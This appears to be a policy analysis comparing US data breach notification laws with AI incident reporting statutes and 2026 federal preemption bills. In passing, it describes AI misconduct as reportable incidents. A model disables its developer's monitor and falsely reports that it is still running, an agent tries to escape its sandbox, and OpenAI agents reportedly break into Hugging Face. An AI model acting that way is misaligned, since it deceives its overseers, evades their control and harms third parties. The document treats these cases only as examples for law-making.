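| A model disables its developer's monitor and reports that it is still running | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No, because no third party is involved | Control incident |
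| An outsider copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | No | An ordinary cybersecurity incident |
| An attacker's hidden instructions make an agent steal hospital files | No, unless someone is hurt | Probably | Not a control incident, because an attacker directed it |
| An agent tries to escape its sandbox and fails | No, unless it deceived its developer | Unclear | Near miss |

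All three are weakest on the theft of model weights. Arnold and Llerena argue that the state laws should cover model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. Since 2002, breach notification laws have treated the theft of data as the event that matters, so this would be the easiest principle for AI legislators to borrow from them.

The federal definition depends on facts that engineers can check quickly: what the agent did, what its instructions were, and which control failed. But almost any coding agent occasionally does something it wasn't asked to do, so whether an incident counted would depend on the word "significant", and the agencies list severity scores for incidents as work still to be done. A state that copied the current definition might receive hundreds of reports about deleted files. Without a severity scale, developers would again decide for themselves which incidents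 were serious.

The practices are also voluntary. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. Until that process exists, the federal definition may matter mainly as wording that state legislators can borrow. That would be unusual, since states mostly modelled their breach laws on one another's.

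### The computing threshold

All three state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that. Some of the year's most capable models may therefore fall outside laws that legislatures wrote to cover such models.

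The comparison depends on which training stages each side counts. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In later stages, such as reinforcement learning, it learns to write code, solve problems and act as an assistant. The statutes count all of these stages, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. If Anthropic's figure covered only pretraining, the models could still be above the threshold.

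The figure apparently covers both. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on Twitter that the figure includes the later stages. This account is second-hand, but it closes the most obvious loophole in the comparison.

California's law adds later training to the computing that went into the "preceding foundation model". Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and spends 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total, 8 × 10^25, is below the law's threshold. The next year the developer trains the same model with another 3 × 10^25 operations and sells the result under a new name. The new model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold even though most of the computing went into the earlier model. Anthropic's statement would understate the legal total for any model built this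 way if it counted only the new training. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN's post, suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI continue pretraining their earlier models.

In distillation, a developer can use a huge model's output to train a smaller one from scratch. The statutes do not clearly count the compute used to train the huge model towards the smaller model's total. New York's original bill had a rule for this, but the state dropped it.

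The threshold determines both which companies have a reporting duty and which incidents it covers. One model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer, so Anthropic probably still qualifies. Nesov guesses that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. But the duty covers only incidents that involve a frontier model, so Anthropic would not have to report a break-in by a Claude model below the threshold, however much damage it did.

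This makes Snow's statement about the Hugging Face intrusion harder to interpret, because he did not say which threshold he meant. He most likely meant the definition of an incident. But if the models involved were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, no behaviour by those models could have triggered the duty, and the argument about deception would be irrelevant.

Better training methods will make the problem worse. Nesov guesses that methods which became available in 2026 deliver the same result with about a third of the computing. On that estimate, a developer could use 10^26 operations, exactly the legal threshold, to match a model that had needed 3 × 10^26. Another threefold gain would reduce the requirement to about 3.3 × 10^25, well below the threshold. With each gain, an unchanged threshold would cover only more capable models and miss models as capable as the ones legislators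 had in mind.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether a model is above the threshold. Nesov estimated that the Opus 4 series of Claude models was first trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, but revised his estimates after Anthropic published its statement. A state official without access to a company's records would presumably do no better.

A developer can still tell in advance whether a law with a computing threshold will apply, because it knows roughly how much computing it plans to use before it starts training. With tests of ability, it finds out only afterwards. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions, to prefer ones that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify. Developers can apply a computing threshold earlier and more simply than most alternatives, so those preferences may protect it even as it becomes less accurate.

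Kaplan's article discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that labs agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures what training achieved, so better methods don't undermine it in the same way. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what makes them useful as agents and presumably much of what makes them dangerous. A statute based on loss alone would ignore this stage of training, which the current laws count.

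A simpler fix would be to use the threshold only to identify companies, then require those companies to report incidents involving any of their models. AB 1's spending threshold is a step toward this, because research budgets don't shrink when training becomes more efficient. But Bauer-Kahan's summary still describes the bill as applying to "frontier developers" and mentions no change to the computing threshold.

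California's first chance to revise its 10^26 threshold comes by 1 January 2027, when the Department of Technology must send the legislature its recommendations on the definitions. It must do so every year after that, according to the department's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. SB 1386 never had an annual review of its $250,000 and 500,000-person thresholds, which legislators copied from state to state and then mostly left alone. But the department can only recommend changes, and if California adopted a new number, the New York and Illinois laws would keep 10^26 until those states changed it too.

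## Firms, fifty laws and the push for one standard

When one state changes a definition or deadline and the others don't, companies that operate in all of them have to follow different rules. Companies have done this with breach notification laws for two decades because Congress never replaced the state laws with a national rule. AI developers have only three state reporting laws to follow, but Congress is already debating whether to override them.

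### One breach, five statutes

Suppose a staffing agency confirmed on 1 March 2026 that an intruder had copied an unencrypted file of its workers' names and Social Security numbers, and judged that the thief was likely to use them. The agency would first sort the workers by home state to see which laws apply. The table uses the deadlines and thresholds in force at the start of 2026.

| State | People in the file | Letters due | Notice to state officials |
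|---|---|---|---|
| California | 6,000 | 31 March (30 days) | Attorney general, within 15 days of the letters (threshold: more than 500 people) |
| Florida | 300 | 31 March (30 days) | None (threshold: 500) |
| Alabama | 900 | 15 April (45 days) | None (threshold: more than 1,000) |
| Texas | 400 | 30 April (60 days) | Attorney general, by 31 March (threshold: 250) |
| Massachusetts | 120 | "As soon as practicable" | Attorney general and consumer affairs office, whatever the number |

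The agency could write to Californians and Floridians in March and to Alabamians and Texans later. That would give it more time but little secrecy, because Texas publishes the breach reports its attorney general receives, and Texans could read about the theft before their letters arrived. Applying the shortest deadline to everyone and sending all 7,720 letters by 31 March would be simpler.

This shortcut doesn't work for the wording. California requires a section headed "What Happened", while Massachusetts forbids the letter to describe the nature of the breach, so the agency needs at least two versions. Because the thief took Social Security numbers, Massachusetts also requires 18 months of free credit monitoring. California requires 12 if the agency was the source of the breach, and the other three states require none. Giving everyone 18 months would mean buying monitoring for 1,600 people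 who have no legal right to it. Companies therefore tend to use one date for everybody and vary the wording and monitoring where a state requires it.

In 2010 Joerling argued that differences in coverage, exemptions, timing and enforcement among the 46 state laws then in force made compliance difficult. Even within California, the statute set no number of days for notice, while the state's official guidelines recommended giving it within ten business days.

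### What the differences cost

Studies have measured what a breach costs companies overall, but none appears to have measured what companies spend because state breach laws differ. Joerling cites a 2006 study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which put the average cost of a breach at $182 per lost record and $4.8 million per company, with a range from $226,000 to $22 million.

In IBM and Ponemon's 2024 study of companies around the world, the average breach cost $4.88 million, of which notification made up about $430,000, or 9 percent. Investigating the intrusion, losing customers and helping victims afterwards each cost far more.

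One national law would save only part of that 9 percent, because companies would still have to find addresses, send letters and inform officials. The main saving would be lawyers' time, which matters more to a small organisation because reading five statutes takes as long for a breach with 700 victims as for one with 7 million. Universities are a good example, because they have former students in every state. Educational institutions accounted for nearly a third of the breaches disclosed between 2005 and 2008, according to figures Joerling cites.

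### Why Congress never passed a general law

Members introduced breach notification bills in nearly every Congress from 2005, and several advanced. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the Personal Data Privacy and Security Act in November 2005, but the full Senate never voted on it. The House passed the Data Accountability and Trust Act in December 2009, but the Senate did not take it up. In April 2015 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Data Security and Breach Notification Act 29 to 20, but the bill never reached the floor.

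The main dispute was over whether a federal law should set a floor, which states could exceed, or a ceiling, which they could not. Companies wanted a ceiling because a floor would have left them complying with the state laws as well as a federal one. State attorneys general and consumer groups wanted a floor because a ceiling would have overridden the stronger state laws.

The 2015 bill would have required notice within 30 days of a company securing its systems, which was stricter than most states' rules at the time. But it applied only where there was a reasonable risk of identity theft or financial harm, and it would have overridden state laws. Californians would have lost the right to hear about breaches that a company judged harmless, as well as their state's rule on stolen medical information. In July 2015, 47 attorneys general urged congressional leaders not to preempt the states.

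Neither side needed a deal badly enough to compromise. Attorneys general already had laws to enforce, and companies had already paid to set up compliance procedures. As more states passed notification laws, a federal bill offered consumers less, because most already had a right to notice. In a 2016 study of breach letters, Fabio Bisogni considered whether a federal law would improve them, but Congress fought mostly over state power.

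Industries also disagreed. Banks had followed federal guidelines on security incidents since 2005 and wanted to keep them, while retailers objected to a new law that would cover them but exempt banks. Several committees in each chamber could claim jurisdiction, so a bill that satisfied one could stall in another.

### Federal rules by sector

Congress and federal agencies required notice or reports in particular sectors. After the 2006 theft of a laptop containing data on more than 28 million veterans and serving personnel, Congress wrote breach rules covering only the Department of Veterans Affairs. Other rules followed for health care, banks, listed companies and critical infrastructure.

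| Rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health data rule (2009) | Health care providers, insurers and their contractors | Discovery of a breach of unsecured health data | 60 days | Patients and the health department; news media if more than 500 people in a state are affected |
| Bank regulators' rule (2022) | Banks | Deciding that a serious computer incident has occurred | 36 hours | The bank's federal regulator |
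| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule (2023) | Companies listed in the US | Deciding that a cyber incident is material to investors | Four business days | The public, through a securities filing |
| Critical infrastructure reporting law (2022) | Companies in sectors such as energy, water and finance | Reasonable belief that a substantial cyber incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency |

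These rules differ partly because they serve different purposes. Patients need to protect themselves, investors need to price a company's shares, and CISA needs to warn other companies about an attack in progress. None of them replaced the state breach laws. The health rule overrides a state law only if a company cannot obey both.

A reporting duty can take years to start even after Congress agrees on one. President Biden signed the critical infrastructure law in March 2022, but companies don't have to report incidents under it until CISA finishes a detailed rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and set a new target of May 2026, more than four years after the signing.

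The same law created a council to sort out the overlaps. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security published the council's findings, which listed 52 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, 45 already in force under 22 agencies and seven proposed. The department recommended a common definition, a shared form and, in most cases, a 72-hour deadline. Federal rules had added to the patchwork because they did not preempt state laws. By then a publicly traded hospital company could have to report one intrusion to the health department, the SEC and dozens of states, and it would later have to report to CISA as well.

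### California's clause for accepting a federal rule

Frontier developers have a much easier task than the staffing agency, since they don't have to sort victims by address. And because New York aligned its RAISE Act with California's definition, one report written within 72 hours can serve every state.

Developers sought relief from overlapping rules even before the first state law passed. In August 2025, seven weeks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI asked him to treat companies as compliant if they followed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final statute offers less relief, since the text that Counsel Stack reproduces allows the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to accept only a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute.

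The federal standard must be aimed at catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. Cal OES designates the standard by regulation, and a developer then declares that it will comply by meeting it. After that declaration, meeting the federal standard counts as meeting California's, and failing to meet it violates California law. If the federal standard no longer satisfies the conditions for designation, Cal OES must withdraw its approval.

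Voluntary federal guidance, once designated, could become binding in California on any developer that chose to follow it. For example, if the guidance asked for reports within 72 hours, a developer that opted in could face a California penalty for reporting late. Under the clause, Cal OES "may" designate a federal standard but does not have to.

California could stop receiving reports if developers take the federal route, because the federal standard does not have to require any report to the state. Cal OES's annual summary covers only incidents it has reviewed, so if every developer took that route, the summary could be empty in a year with many incidents. Cal OES could avoid this by designating only a standard that gives states access to the reports.

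### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress's first attempts to override state AI laws would not have replaced them with federal rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, after 40 state attorneys general opposed it. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Most of the 2026 proposals would combine preemption with federal duties for AI developers.

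| Proposal | Incidents covered | Deadline and recipient | Effect on state reporting laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Unauthorised access to model weights, failure of safeguards, loss of control | 15 days, to the Commerce Department's AI centre | Blocks state laws on model development for three years |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (June) | Attempts by a model to evade control, dangerous capabilities, weight theft, near misses | 7 days, to the Commerce Department | No clause overriding them |
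| FRONTIER Act (July) | California's four kinds, two of them without the injury condition | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk, to a new Commerce official or the police | Blocks them, with no end date |
| Senate draft (September) | No text published | No text published | Would override state AI laws |
| House outline (November) | Outline only | Outline only | Keeps stronger state laws |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but kept laws on activities after a model's release. States might therefore still have been able to require reports on models already on the market. However, Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois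 would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The draft met opposition from the left and the right. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn a floor into a ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The legal research institute LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but advised against passing it, saying a similar bill with narrower preemption would be an excellent first step.

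### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Seven weeks later, and two days after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (2026). It defines a critical safety incident much as California does, but theft of model weights and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably qualify, although the bill leaves "loss of control" undefined, as the state laws do.

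Penalties would also be heavier. All frontier developers could be fined, not only those with more than $500 million in revenue, and each day of a violation would count separately. A developer that hid an incident for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million under California's law. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the reports and could sue, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would pause theirs.

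In return, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. "New" could mean obligations created after the bill passes, or any that go beyond the bill's own. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office points to the broader reading, because it names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the target. State breach notification laws would survive, since they apply to all kinds of organisation, not just AI developers.

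Supporters praised this preemption as narrower than the June draft's. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that it should inspire confidence. The preemption does cover fewer subjects, but it overrides state incident reporting laws more completely because it explicitly names reporting and has no expiry date.

The bill would also stop states from requiring some reports that the federal government would not collect. Its reporting duty covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its ban on state rules covers incidents involving "an AI model", whatever its size. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below that threshold, according to Kaplan's article of 4 December. If one of them broke into a hospital's systems, Anthropic would not have to file a federal report, and no state could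 require one under an AI law. The heading of the clause containing the ban mentions "frontier AI", so a court might read the ban more narrowly.

Federal officials could not close that gap by lowering the threshold, because the bill allows the Commerce Department only to raise it. The department must consider gains in training efficiency, but those gains are a reason to lower the threshold. The bill also does not make its preemption of state laws depend on its reporting duty, so the preemption might remain if a court struck down the duty.

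Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has better reporting rules, although its seven-day deadline is slower. Developers would have to report attempted thefts of model weights that had a credible chance of success, as well as events that were likely to cause serious harm and failed to do so only by luck. Commerce officials could demand documents and issue subpoenas, powers that the FRONTIER Act does not give them. The bill also lets Commerce decide which models to cover based on their capabilities, so more efficient training would not shrink its reach.

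Moran's bill would bar governments from using a report to regulate or punish the developer that filed it, except for violations of the reporting rules. Officials could still act on the same facts if they found them independently. Wei and Heim recommend a similar separation between learning from accidents and assigning blame. A developer might be more candid under such a rule, but it might also report early to make enforcement harder.

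By late 2026 none of these proposals was close to becoming law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

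On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined a bill that would keep stronger state laws (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It is the clearest proposal for a federal minimum standard, but the outline leaves open the hardest question, which is how to decide whether a state law is stronger than the federal one. For example, a state law that required reports within 24 hours but covered fewer kinds of incident would be stricter in one respect and weaker in another.

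### The White House reporting process

The executive branch may start collecting reports before Congress agrees on a law. The White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosures in October, and a senior defence official is in charge of designing the process for them. Without a statute, the White House has no obvious way to fine a company that does not report.

The federal government has other ways to apply pressure. According to CSIS, the Commerce Department's AI centre already has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release. The government could ask for incident reports as part of those agreements, and it is also a large customer. A few companies that depend on federal goodwill may well report without a legal duty, but voluntary reporting would not have worked for the thousands of organisations that breach laws cover.

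The process would not override state law, because a White House instruction cannot do so on its own. It might still displace state reporting through California's clause, if the government published guidance that Cal OES considered equivalent. But Cal OES would find it hard to assess a confidential process run by a defence official. If it did not accept the process as equivalent, developers would have to report to Washington as well as to the states, much as listed companies had to tell the SEC about breaches they had already reported elsewhere.

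### How soon, and on whose terms

There are good reasons to expect a federal AI reporting law within two decades, sooner than Congress managed for breaches. Only about five companies would fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier, so negotiators don't have to reconcile the interests of banks, retailers, hospitals and universities. Breach letters mainly helped the people who received them, but federal officials also want AI reports for their own use, since an escaped AI agent could matter to national security.

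The states have also done much of the drafting for a federal law. CSIS found that the more burdensome state proposals failed, while those closer to companies' existing practice became law. It argues that Congress should build on the laws that passed. The FRONTIER Act does this by reusing California's categories, Illinois's 72-hour deadline and annual audits.

The companies' numbers make a federal standard seem more urgent than it is. As long as the three state definitions match, it would save a developer only a few submissions per incident. The pressure for a federal standard would grow if California passed AB 1, with its 24-hour deadline and wider definition, and New York and Illinois kept their current laws. Even then, a developer could apply California's rule everywhere, as companies have long done with the shortest breach deadline.

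The industry is divided too. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigns for a single national framework. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. A few companies can lobby effectively when they agree, but when they disagree, each can help block the others' preferred bill.

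The election has made a pure federal ceiling on state laws less likely. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect state laws to remain a patchwork even if Congress produces a federal standard. The 2026 bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who would normally become its chair, released her own plan for catastrophic AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. President Trump, whose administration wants preemption, can veto a law that leaves the states free to go further. Each side can therefore block the other's legislation, as in the fight over breach notification.

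A federal reporting duty that leaves state laws in place is therefore more likely to come first, whether from the White House or as part of a larger bill. If Congress passes a single standard, the most plausible bargain is one like the FRONTIER Act's, in which federal law caps what states can require and state attorneys general help enforce it. That could be an improvement at first, because the bill defines an incident more broadly than any state law now in force.

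The damage from a federal ceiling on state requirements would come later. If Congress had imposed one on breach laws in 2005, covering only the usual short list of numbers, no state could have added medical data, passwords or fingerprints, and people would have had to wait for Congress or a federal agency to act. AI incidents are changing much faster than identity theft did. A federal ceiling would do less damage if officials could widen its definition and lower its threshold, but the FRONTIER Act allows neither.

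## Whether the patchwork improved what firms disclose

Because Congress never replaced the state breach laws, researchers could compare fifty versions of the same duty. They have studied whether companies disclosed more breaches, whether notices became more useful, and whether thieves did less harm with stolen data. One improvement doesn't guarantee another, since a state could receive twice as many notices and find all of them useless. The evidence is fairly good that some provisions brought more breaches to public attention. The notices seem to have improved little, and any fall in identity theft was probably small.

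### Identity theft

The best-known estimate comes from Romanosky and colleagues, whose 2011 article found that breach notification laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1 percent. (The figure was 5.7 percent in an earlier draft.) They counted the complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) between 2002 and 2009, in six-month periods, which gave them 800 observations. In simplified form, their basic model is:

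complaints = β × law + controls + state effect + period effect + error

"Law" is 1 if the state had a breach law in force during that period and 0 otherwise. The state effect absorbs lasting differences between states, such as Nevada's high rate of identity theft, and the period effect absorbs nationwide changes. β then measures how differently identity theft changed once a state had a law. The controls include income, unemployment and complaints about other kinds of fraud.

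FTC complaints are an awkward measure of harm because a notification law that worked could raise the number of complaints. A breach letter can prompt someone to check their bank statements, discover a theft and report it.

The size of the effect is also hard to interpret, because thieves get personal data in many ways, including from stolen wallets and post. The FTC data cover identity theft of every kind, so the 6.1 percent makes more sense as a fall in the total than as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, which is how the article describes it. If breaches caused 35 percent of identity theft, the highest share that Romanosky and colleagues mention, the laws would have prevented about 17 percent of breach-related cases (6.1 ÷ 35). If the share was only 11 percent, a survey figure cited in *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020), they would have prevented 55 percent. It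 is hard to believe that letters prevented more than half of breach-related cases, so either breaches cause more identity theft than that survey suggests or the 6.1 percent is too high.

Bisogni and Asghari found a smaller drop in identity theft when they extended the period to 2017. Their model gives each state its own baseline but assumes that the baselines are related, which limits the influence of unusual states. Passing a law was associated with a 2.5 percent fall in identity theft, plus or minus 3 points, so the true effect could be zero. A rise of one percentage point in a state's property crime rate was associated with an 11 percent rise in identity theft.

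They suggest that later laws changed less because large companies had already adopted notice procedures to comply with earlier ones. If so, all of these studies probably underestimate the laws' combined effect. For example, a company that wrote to Alabamians because 46 other states required letters made Alabama appear to do well without a law of its own.

### Which provisions mattered

Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* uses FTC complaints up to 2020 to estimate the effect of each provision separately. He explains the reasoning by comparing two states. Colorado's rate of identity theft complaints fell from 92.5 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 89 in 2007, after it adopted a breach law. The rate in New Mexico, which had no law, rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado would otherwise have followed New Mexico's path, its law prevented 8 complaints per 100,000 people (3.5 + 4.5).

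Two states rarely follow the same trend, so Kesari's actual method, staggered synthetic control, replaces New Mexico with a weighted average of several states that lacked the provision. He set the weights so that the average tracked the state that adopted the provision as closely as possible before the change. The estimated effect is the gap between them afterwards.

| Provision | Change in identity theft complaints |
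|---|---|
| First breach law, whatever its terms | −5.6% |
| Notice to the attorney general or another state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Deadline of a set number of days | −9.3% |
| Right of individuals to sue | −3.4% |
| Notice required when thieves take encrypted data and its key | −11.5% |
| No exception for breaches unlikely to cause harm | +4.9% |

These effects can't simply be added together, because legislatures often pass several provisions at once. Florida's 2014 act shortened the deadline and introduced notice to the attorney general, so the same fall in complaints could be counted as an effect of both. The deadline estimate is also less reliable than the others, because the synthetic states matched the real ones least closely before the change.

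Kesari reports that an earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, with data up to 2015, also linked notice to regulators, notice to credit agencies and a right to sue with less identity theft, but got the opposite results for deadlines, encryption rules and harm exceptions. Notice to regulators is therefore the most credible of the large effects. Even the first row of the table is doubtful, since Kesari writes elsewhere in the article that there is little evidence the basic duty to notify affected identity theft. Vaaler and Greenwood, who found no fall in breaches, found no effect on identity theft either.

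The last row is the most surprising, because a harm exception lets companies leave some breaches undisclosed. One possible explanation is that people who receive many letters about harmless breaches stop reading them. Another is that more letters prompt more complaints without any increase in thefts, though Kesari doubts this because other evidence that notices increase complaints is weak.

He also estimates the dollar value of each provision, counting a case of identity theft as $6,900, which is $1,300 in losses plus 200 hours of the victim's time at $28 an hour. On this basis, requiring notice to regulators would save about $243 million a year. His table lists the cost of having no harm exception as $345 million, but his formula gives about $117 million. The table seems to be based on 15.15 extra complaints per 100,000 people instead of his estimate of 5.15.

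### Companies' security

Breach laws are also supposed to make companies improve their security to avoid sending embarrassing letters. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, tested this by measuring the age of the software that runs companies' websites, since old versions often have known flaws that hackers can use. A web server's reply to a browser usually names its software and version, and Murciano-Goroff used replies saved by the Internet Archive, a non-profit that preserves old web pages, to track 213,810 companies.

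To isolate the effect of California's 2002 law, he compared about 15,000 businesses that served mostly local customers, such as restaurants, florists and nursing homes. The law gave an Ohio florist little reason to change, since it was unlikely to hold Californians' data. Among businesses using Apache, the most popular server software, those in California ran software 1.7 to 2.7 percent newer than they would otherwise have had, a difference of ten days to two weeks. For businesses with more than 250 employees, the difference was about 7 to 8 percent. Businesses using Microsoft's server software showed no significant change, but their servers' replies revealed only major versions, so he could not see smaller updates.

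Even the gain among Apache users would have prevented very few break-ins. Murciano-Goroff estimated how the odds of a publicly known hack rise with the age of the software. He writes that each extra month raises the odds by 18.5 percent, but his model uses the logarithm of age, so the 18.5 percent applies to software about 2.7 times as old. Software 1.7 to 2.7 percent newer therefore lowers the odds of a hack by only 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

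Companies may have improved their security in other ways. Miller and Tucker found that hospitals encrypted more data in states whose breach laws exempted encrypted data. The exemption let hospitals avoid sending notification letters, and it seems to have influenced them more than a general fear of bad publicity influenced the Apache users.

### More breaches became public

Researchers can count only the breaches that someone makes public, so a higher count may mean more disclosure, more breaches or both. *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) divides the hidden breaches into three groups: those companies never detect, those they detect but tell no one about, and those they tell the victims about without the news reaching the public.

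They suspected that the last group was large. In 2014 the attorneys general of California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont published the letters they received. Those letters covered about 40 percent of the breaches listed that year by the Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC), a non-profit that keeps a national record, although the four states had only 14 percent of the country's firms. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, since a national company with customers in Vermont has to notify those customers wherever it is based.

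They modelled 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015 by state and sector to measure the effect of each provision. They assumed that a hospital or shop was equally likely to have a breach in any state, so they attributed differences in the counts to differences in the laws.

| Provision | Change in publicly reported breaches | Without finance and general business |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general receives notices and publishes them | +43% | +28%, not significant |
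| Attorney general receives notices but doesn't publish them | +5%, not significant | −12%, not significant |
| Credit reporting agencies receive notices | +34% | +24% |
| Exception for breaches unlikely to cause harm | −21% | +2%, not significant |

The last column comes from a check in Bisogni and colleagues' appendix. The ITRC lists a breach under the state where the company has its headquarters, but the law that applies depends on where the victims live. The check reduces that error by leaving out the two sectors with the most national companies. They call their results robust, but the effect of the harm exception disappeared here. The effect of notice to credit agencies held up best.

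There is other evidence that publication matters. Bisogni and Asghari found that reported breaches rose by 28 percent, plus or minus 12 points, when an attorney general published the notices. Passing a breach law raised the count by only 11 percent, plus or minus 12 points. Publication also brought smaller breaches to light. The median known breach involved 6,000 records in states where the attorney general received notices but kept them private and credit agencies received none. It was much lower in states that published.

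Bisogni and colleagues then estimated that the public would have known about 1,264 breaches in 2015, rather than the 781 actually reported, if every state had published notices, required notice to credit agencies and dropped its harm exception. The estimate relies partly on the doubtful harm exception result and excludes breaches that companies failed to detect or illegally concealed.

Publishing companies' breach letters had no clear effect on identity theft. Bisogni and Asghari see this as good news, because it suggests that companies were already writing to their customers whether or not an official published the letters. On that reading, publication mostly helped researchers, journalists and security specialists.

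### What the letters left out

Bisogni (2016), in *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws*, coded 445 of the letters to customers that those four states published in 2014. Only 166 gave both the date of the breach and the date the company discovered it, and 70 gave neither. The dates that companies did provide show long delays.

| Cause of the breach | Breach to discovery | Discovery to letter | Breach to letter |
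|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking or malware | 158 days | 39 days | 157 days |
| Theft by an insider | 250 days | 45 days | 258 days |
| Lost or stolen papers and devices | 18 days | 39 days | 50 days |
| Accidental disclosure | 78 days | 33 days | 112 days |
| All causes | 113 days | 38 days | 133 days |

The columns show averages, and the first two don't add up to the third because different letters gave different dates. A few very old breaches raise the averages, and the median time from breach to letter was 58 days. Still, most of the delay in hacking cases came before the company discovered the breach, and a deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten that part. Bisogni and colleagues reanalysed the 2014 letters and found nothing in the four states' laws that made companies write sooner after discovery.

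About 80 percent of the 445 letters explained reasonably clearly what had happened, but others left out basic facts. A financial adviser working under the Ameriprise name wrote that someone had broken into the office and set the building on fire, but said only that it had happened "recently". None of the letters said how many records were stolen.

Bisogni classed 23 percent of the letters as playing down the breach. Companies used a reassuring tone in 45 percent of letters about accidental disclosures, where they were more obviously at fault, but in 18 percent of letters about hacking. That is a poor way to warn people, because a customer's risk doesn't depend on whose fault the breach was.

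Later letters were hard to read as well. *You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou et al., 2019) analysed 161 notices and rated 97 percent of them difficult or fairly difficult to read. Many used hedging words such as "may" and "might", which made it unclear whether the reader's data was involved.

Notices have since become less informative, even while states were adding deadlines and new types of data to their laws. According to the ITRC, 65 percent of notices in 2024 did not explain how the attacker got in, and the share rose to 69 percent in the first half of 2025. Companies may worry that each fact they disclose gives class-action lawyers more evidence.

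### Did variety among the states help?

Companies tended to give officials better information than they gave customers. Bisogni noticed that companies often told the attorney general how many people a breach had affected but left the number out of the letters they sent to customers at about the same time, though they plainly knew it. An official can ask for the number on a form, while a customer has to rely on whatever the company decides to write.

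In 2014 only fifteen states specified what a breach notification letter had to contain, and only four of those required the date of the breach. Companies could leave out the date when writing to customers in other states. The patchwork of state laws therefore didn't guarantee good notices, though some companies probably followed the stricter rules everywhere.

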